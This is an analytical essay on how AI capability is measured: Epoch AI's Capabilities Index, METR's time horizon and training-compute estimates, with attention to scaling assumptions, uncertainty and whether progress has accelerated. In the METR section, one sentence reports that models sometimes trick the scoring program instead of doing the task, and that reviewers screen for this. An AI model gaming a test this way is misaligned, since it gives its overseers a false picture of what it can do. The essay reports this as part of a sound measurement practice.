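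The abilities tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are also getting harder to measure, according to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The ECI can outlast any one benchmark, but only as long as people keep paying for new ones that overcome this difficulty.

The index also has a short record of less than four years, because Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023, which have too few scores.

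### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the ECI only looks like an interval scale, because its equal steps come from the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes almost five times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line both gains would take the same amount. Nobody has found out which curve is right by studying AI models, and Epoch AI uses the logistic curve because it is the convention.

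Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers convert ranks on an IQ test into positions on a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem in itself. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, with R² values (the share of the variation in scores that a method accounts for) of 0.864 and 0.868. The overall results are similar with either choice. Lewis is more worried that the method gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, apart from shifting and stretching it. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way.

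The assumption matters because people design benchmarks around current models. Suppose AI progress were slowing down while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability. Scores on each new benchmark would still rise quickly, so progress could look steady from the scores alone. The method distinguishes this case from steady progress by estimating each benchmark's slope, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on the assumption of a common shape.

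When Lewis ran Epoch AI's code, he found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Epoch AI argues that progress sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but Lewis suspects that the change in benchmarks explains part of the apparent speed-up. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Slopes would also be steeper if the new benchmarks were more discriminating and the method had correctly accounted for that.

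The mix of skills tested by the pool of benchmarks can also skew the scale. Adding several hard programming benchmarks gives programming more weight and raises the scores of models that are good at it. Ho and colleagues found that models do have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

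Statisticians could avoid some of these assumptions, but Lewis thinks each alternative has a drawback. If they used only benchmarks with identical slopes, one unit would always multiply the odds of success by the same factor. This would give a true interval scale, but only for answering benchmark questions. They could instead drop the assumption about the curve's shape and keep a scale that applies to any set of tests but gives only an order.

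### What the index predicts well

The strongest argument for the ECI is that one number per model and two per benchmark account for most of the differences in scores. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single scale of general capability reflects a real property of the models and is more than a convention.

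The combined scale also predicts METR's time horizon well, though that is a different kind of measure. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a known time horizon to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest as a check. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A few single benchmarks beat the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but they shared so few models with METR's data that their high values could easily be luck. METR's results are now part of the ECI's own pool, so agreement between today's index and the time horizon is less impressive.

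These successes support the order of the models and the rough size of large gaps. They don't show that the steps are equal. To see why, replace every capability C by c = e^C and every difficulty D by d = e^D. The formula becomes

score = c^α/(c^α + d^α),

and every prediction stays exactly the same. But a model that was 1 unit ahead is now 2.7 times as high on the scale, and a steady yearly gain has become exponential growth. No set of benchmark scores, however large, could show which version is the true scale of capability.

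Epoch AI claims less for the ECI than many people who use its chart do. It says that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI. For example, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Lewis concedes that capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250. I still find his main point convincing. We can safely infer from a large ECI gap that one model is clearly better than another, but to conclude that progress was twice as fast this year, we would at least need support from some other kind of measure.

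Even the order in which the ECI ranks models can be distorted. The pool still contains SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks some models can recite from memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks and so give their models a higher ECI than they deserve. It sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than they look.

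### Indexes as a test for acceleration

AI companies want to know whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development. A simple check using an index of this type is to fit one line to the best models before a certain date and another to the best models after it, then compare the slopes. The ratio of the slopes does not depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit, because changing the zero leaves both slopes the same and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3 that would be the same in the 2025 paper's units.

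However, the ratio depends on the scale having equal steps, which Lewis disputes. Stretching the upper part of the scale would increase the ratio and compressing that part would reduce it, without changing the order of the models.

Anthropic compared slopes in this way in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It used its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page of notes on the subject, traces this version to the evaluations Anthropic carries out under its safety policy. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The data cover about 300 models, but few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not comparable with the ECI.

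Outsiders cannot train on a company's private tests, and the company can write harder ones as soon as the old ones become too easy for its models. But outsiders also cannot check whether a change in the trend comes from the models or from the new tests. They cannot check this for a steady rise either, such as the one Google DeepMind reported for its internal index in October 2026.

The public scores also show a possible acceleration. Extending the reasoning models' trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini, which had an ECI of about 137 in September 2024, gives roughly 167 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about half a year ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues also describe its score as above the earlier trend. A single model, measured a week after a change of method, is weak evidence of acceleration, and the next few releases will be more informative.

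### High scores and ordinary work

Epoch AI has tested how well models with a high ECI can do its own staff's work. In October 2026 its researcher Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart summarized the answer to whether the models could automate Epoch AI as "not yet".

Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the ECI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

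This is a small trial at one unusual employer, and a model can miss a standard narrowly or by a lot. It still shows how little can be inferred about work from an ECI of 174. The ECI includes tests meant to resemble paid work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but combines them with chess puzzles and mathematics problems. Someone deciding whether to give a model a job would learn more from testing it on 11 tasks taken from that job than from its ECI.

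The index is also a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model built for hacking or biology could fit that description. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyberattacks, with extra benchmarks. A model can also be dangerous without a record ECI. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had an ECI of 152 when the best model had 162.

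## Task length in human hours: METR's time horizon

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured in the time a skilled person would take. This gives the benchmark a physical unit that everybody knows, whereas an ECI of 174 is meaningless to someone unfamiliar with the scale. Hours can also be compared as ratios, unlike ECI points.

### From stopwatch to horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from about a second to just under 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

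METR hires professionals and times them doing the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically try each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

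METR then runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

This is the ECI's logistic curve, except that the difficulty of each task is measured by how long it takes a human. The slope is β, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The AI model's "80% horizon" is therefore one hour.

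The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Hours have no top, but the task set does

There is no limit to how long a task can be, so a time horizon could in principle reach a year or a century. But METR can only measure horizons at the lengths its tasks cover. If a model solved all 228 tasks, its success rate would not fall to 50% at any length tested, so the data would put no upper limit on its horizon.

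Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and more if some fail. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31. The other 26 times are estimates, so the time horizon relies least on measured human times in the range where the best models now are.

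Time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, and has warned there since then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

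The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which describes the lengths of the longer tasks as estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

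If that is right, progress in 2026 has been near the upper end of what Cotra expected. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. An advantage of using hours is that such forecasts are easy to state and check.

### What moves when METR changes the tasks

The January revision replaced or altered many tasks, and METR measured some of the same models again. These are their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals:

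| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate in the table is within the old interval, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and by August its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes. METR (2026) had already conceded, in a note on the measure's limitations, that nobody could tell whether this model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

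METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its old task suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Its trend from 2019 to the present therefore combines results from two sets of tasks.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of one- to two-hour tasks but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It had solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

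Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate much less than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same.

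An error that grows with task length would not cancel out of the growth rate. If the strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short relative to its times for other tasks, and real growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### From 293 minutes to 719

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes. That is 2.45 times as long, or about 1.3 doublings, which is a sizeable but plausible step on a logarithmic chart.

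Opus 4.6's time horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, which was 293 minutes. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that if ability rises in proportion to minutes, this one version upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He admits that the comparison may be unfair, because the uncertainty intervals are wide at this end of the scale and the step at the 80% horizon was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 ran up to 729 minutes, slightly above the central estimate for Opus 4.6. But the problem with treating ability as proportional to minutes doesn't depend on these two models.

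When a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as the previous total. This makes sense for training compute, since a new run can use twice as many operations as the previous record. It is much harder to believe that each doubling of the time horizon adds as much ability as all the progress before it.

Lewis also compares the horizons with the raw score, meaning the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The horizon is close to an exponential of the score, with each 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling:

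horizon ≈ constant × 2^(score/6).

By this rule, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is about 8 points.

The spacing of the tasks largely explains the 6-point gain. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so the range from one second to 30 hours covers 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each would contain 6% of the tasks, and a model that could handle tasks twice as long would gain about 6 points. The same results therefore show exponential growth when measured in hours and nearly linear growth when measured in points.

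The time horizon is still more than a relabelling, because it works only if human time predicts which tasks models fail, and that could have turned out to be false. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video understanding, the correlation between human time and AI success was low.

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in the time horizon reflects how long people take on harder problems. As problems get harder for someone, the time needed grows exponentially, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this. METR also found that its own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the hired professionals. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a certain kind of person, and the logarithm of the horizon may be a better measure of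 ability than the horizon itself. Lewis accepts that the data also fit the opposite reading, in which time is the right measure and ability does grow exponentially.

But even equal steps on the logarithmic chart are not equally hard. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of human time, while Nguyen and Fithian allow the relation to curve. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

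They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons on the logarithmic chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at these tasks, but with partly wrong labels in minutes.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In METR's original data, which covered models released between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but this was based on six data points. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days since the start of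 2024. The ECI has also risen faster since about the middle of 2024.

Epoch AI thinks the acceleration is real. In April 2026 it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, each time using only the earlier data, and checked how well each curve predicted what came next. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A plausible cause is that developers began using far more inference and more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) within the same few months.

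Lewis offers another explanation. The shortest quarter or so of METR's tasks come from SWAA, a collection of single small steps in software work. Most of the others come from HCAST, where a model has to carry out many steps in a row. If a task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. A steady improvement in per-step success would therefore raise scores slowly on SWAA and quickly on HCAST, and the trend would bend upwards where the tasks change from one collection to the other. The trend does bend at about that point, when models pass a raw score of roughly 25%.

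An oddity in the fitted curve supports this. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%, though better results should not lower it. This makes sense if HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA, because a single curve fitted to both is then a compromise between them. With perfect scores on the short tasks, the curve can fit the steeper HCAST results more closely, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

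Lewis has a similar suspicion about the ECI's newer, steeper benchmarks, many of which test reasoning. If he is right, the two series agree because both began to include reasoning models' results on reasoning tests at about the same time, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and each side can explain this. Lewis would expect a straight line because WeirdML is a single test whose scores separate models gradually across its whole range. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so a bend in the trend would be hard to detect.

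Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates follow METR's chart closely, so the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to have created the bend. Nguyen and Fithian can't rule out Lewis's explanation, though, because their method also assumes that all tasks distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker models.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a change of about a fifth, but the speed-up to be explained is roughly twofold. This comparison is not decisive, because both versions of the suite join SWAA to HCAST. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

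Both accounts predict that the faster pace will continue, so more data from new models won't show which is right. Refitting METR's results with separate slopes for SWAA and HCAST would be a better test. If the bend disappeared, Lewis would be right about the time horizon. Researchers could also run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks that separates them evenly over the whole range, if the old models are still available. For WeirdML, they could give the models tools and more attempts. If the reasoning models then rose above the old trend, Epoch AI's explanation would look much stronger.

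### What an eight-hour horizon means

METR's answers to common questions mostly correct misreadings of the time horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take eight hours for a new employee or contractor who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a day's work. It also doesn't mean that the model works alone for eight hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

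The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals the next. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, because they involve other people and a program can't score the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

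The available evidence on productivity also loosely fits the time horizon. Lewis points out that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR first found that AI slowed software engineers down by 20%, then that it sped them up by perhaps 20%, with many caveats.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. Converting ECI scores into METR's unit gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but a gap this large is still a strong reason not to use the benchmark figure to predict what a model will do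 in an office.

The time horizon is more relevant to risk than a general index because its tasks cover cybersecurity and building AI systems. But automating AI research also takes judgement, which the November update tested separately. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used internal evidence from Anthropic to study research speed at the company.

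## Training compute, counted in operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Measuring it doesn't require a test, so it cannot saturate as METR's task suite is starting to. But the companies with the best models have mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate it, so outsiders have to estimate them.

### Two formulas and a fallback

The first formula starts from the size of the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. During training the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, is therefore

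training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text twice, every token counts twice.

The rule assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts, so the formula should count only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8×10^24 FLOP. Using all 235 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure more than ten times too high.

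The rule is approximate even for ordinary models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the first transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6×10^18, or 38% more. Most of the gap comes from the tables in which the model looks up each word, because these contain many parameters but need no arithmetic. In a large model, these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

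The second formula starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, which is below 100% because they often wait for memory or for each other. If 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 35% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is about 3×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%, so someone who knew the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of this run, but not its utilisation, could only place the total between 2.6×10^26 and 4.3×10^26 FLOP.

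The peak speed also depends on the number format. MedBERT's developers reported that they used one V100 chip for a week to train the medical language model, but they didn't report the number format. The format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

The estimate for GPT-4 was based on the number of chips used and how long they ran. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would have performed 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP implies that the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed.

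Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has the numbers, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. When it can use neither formula, it sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known values, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

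A training compute series that includes estimates inferred from benchmark scores partly measures output as well as input. Epoch AI therefore recommends excluding these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores. It also doesn't apply this estimation method to reasoning models, whose scores depend on inference as well as training.

Epoch AI labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90% sure they are correct to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than that of any model in the database. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the label indicates.

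These errors do less harm here than they would in most statistics because training compute grows so fast. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is a little over two years. Random errors also largely average out in a trend fitted to hundreds of models. Errors matter much more when comparing two models, or one model with a fixed threshold.

### The record since 2010

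AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in 2012, took 4.7×10^17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5.0×10^26, a billion times as much.

Epoch AI's headline figure for growth in training compute since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year. The regression table under the same chart lists 4.7-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Over ten years, this small difference nearly doubles the total growth, from 2.7 million-fold to 5.3 million-fold.

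The regression covers 428 "notable" models, meaning those with many citations, record results, wide use or historical importance. Release date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of their training compute, because notable models released around the same time vary widely in size. Among those from 2023, training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took a billion times as many operations as training PeptideBERT, a small biology model. The trend therefore describes the field as a whole but doesn't closely predict the compute of any particular model.

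Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models alone has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

"Frontier" has more than one definition here. The 5× trend follows language models that were among the top five by training compute when they came out. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a frontier model is one that was in the top ten among all AI models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* has growth rates for several such groups, using data up to May 2024:

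| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Top 10 at release | from 2010 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | after a slowdown in 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Top 10, with them | after a slowdown in 2018 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
| Top 10 language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

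Epoch AI found similar growth rates for every group size from the top one to the top 20. The choice of field and starting year affects the rate a lot. Language models at first used far less training compute than the largest AI systems and caught up in about 2020, so a language-model trend that starts in 2017 includes the catching up and is almost twice as steep.

The two AlphaGo systems show how much the estimated growth rate can depend on a few old entries. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in 2017, and most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from. In the 2024 analysis, they used so much more compute than other models that including them lowered the later growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3×. In the list behind Epoch AI's 4.4× chart, which runs to September 2025, AlphaGo Zero has only 6.5×10^20 FLOP. That is a tenth of the figure for Google's 2016 translation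 system, so AlphaGo Zero is no longer an outlier. Epoch AI has evidently either revised the estimate or changed what it includes.

Despite this, extrapolating the trend has worked well. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 (3×10^23 FLOP), growth of 4× a year gives 1×10^25 by March 2023, and growth of 5× gives 3×10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2×10^25. But this test uses growth rates that Epoch AI fitted afterwards. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2× (all notable models) and 6.9× (the top ten), which give 8×10^24 and 7×10^25. That range is still a decent forecast for a quantity that grew about 70-fold in three years.

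### What developers stopped publishing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most compute-intensive models. These are the inputs to the two formulas. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

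The gaps already existed in 2023, when Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 44 of the year's 70 notable models, excluding later variants of the same model, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Compute data for frontier models was worse by mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It had no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated the figures for nine of the other 25 as high-precision. Those nine models came from ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and xAI, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might belong on the list.

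Some of the figures changed substantially within months. GPT-4.5's more than tripled, from 6.4×10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 list to 2.1×10^26 in the list that runs to September 2025. Grok 3's figure fell from 4.6×10^26 to 3.5×10^26, although Epoch AI had rated the first figure high-precision. Claude Opus 4 had a speculative figure of 1.5×10^26 in the earlier list and doesn't appear in the later one.

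The later list also has no entry for GPT-5, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI tops the compute record for 2025, but it's hard to know how much of this is because it trained the largest models and how much is because outsiders could see more of what it was doing. The entries for 2025 may never be complete. This is a serious defect in a series whose main attraction is supposed to be stability, since a FLOP will mean the same thing in 2045.

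### Which operations belong to a model?

Even a company with perfect records would have to decide which operations to count. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token estimates the compute used to train a model on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it learns from, which takes extra computation.

Epoch AI's total for a model includes pre-training (the first and largest stage) and the training of any pretrained model the developer built on. It records "finetuning" in a separate column and relies on the developer's description to tell the two apart, so similar operations can end up in different columns. To give a sense of the amounts involved, Epoch AI lists 3.4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, so the extra training added a little under a fifth.

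For older models, including post-training made almost no difference to the compute total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. That changed with the first reasoning models in September 2024. One estimate that Epoch AI mentions is that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

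Synthetic data is harder to account for. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, has it write training text for a small one, and then uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train the small one. The small model's training compute is 5×10^24 FLOP if only its own run counts and 1.05×10^26 if the large model's run counts too, a factor of 21. Counting both runs seems fairer, but if the large model writes text for ten small ones, its training compute is included in all ten totals. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs, raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to count the large model's compute but doesn't settle it.

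Developers know that it matters whether a larger model helped train a new one. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few other entries on the list include such an assurance.

Of these problems, number precision matters least for the long-run trend. Epoch AI does not adjust for it, and even counts integer operations for some early models. If halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, moving from 32 to 8 bits yields four times as many operations from similar hardware. That is a large difference when comparing two models, but it equals only about ten months of growth in the frontier trend, and developers can't keep shortening their numbers for long.

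### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

By Epoch AI's figures, each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 to 160 times as much training compute as the one before: 1.8×10^19 FLOP for GPT-1, 1.9×10^21 for GPT-2, 3.1×10^23 for GPT-3 and 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at 2×10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has no figure for GPT-5, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the training compute for either model.

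The explanation is post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would have achieved the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI based the tenfold estimate on limited data and warns that the saving varies between benchmarks.

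This shows that OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get a better one. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to a lack of time. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take a while to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

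OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. The run would have used about half the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve its users and test ideas. Josh You said this would have been "pretty irresponsible".

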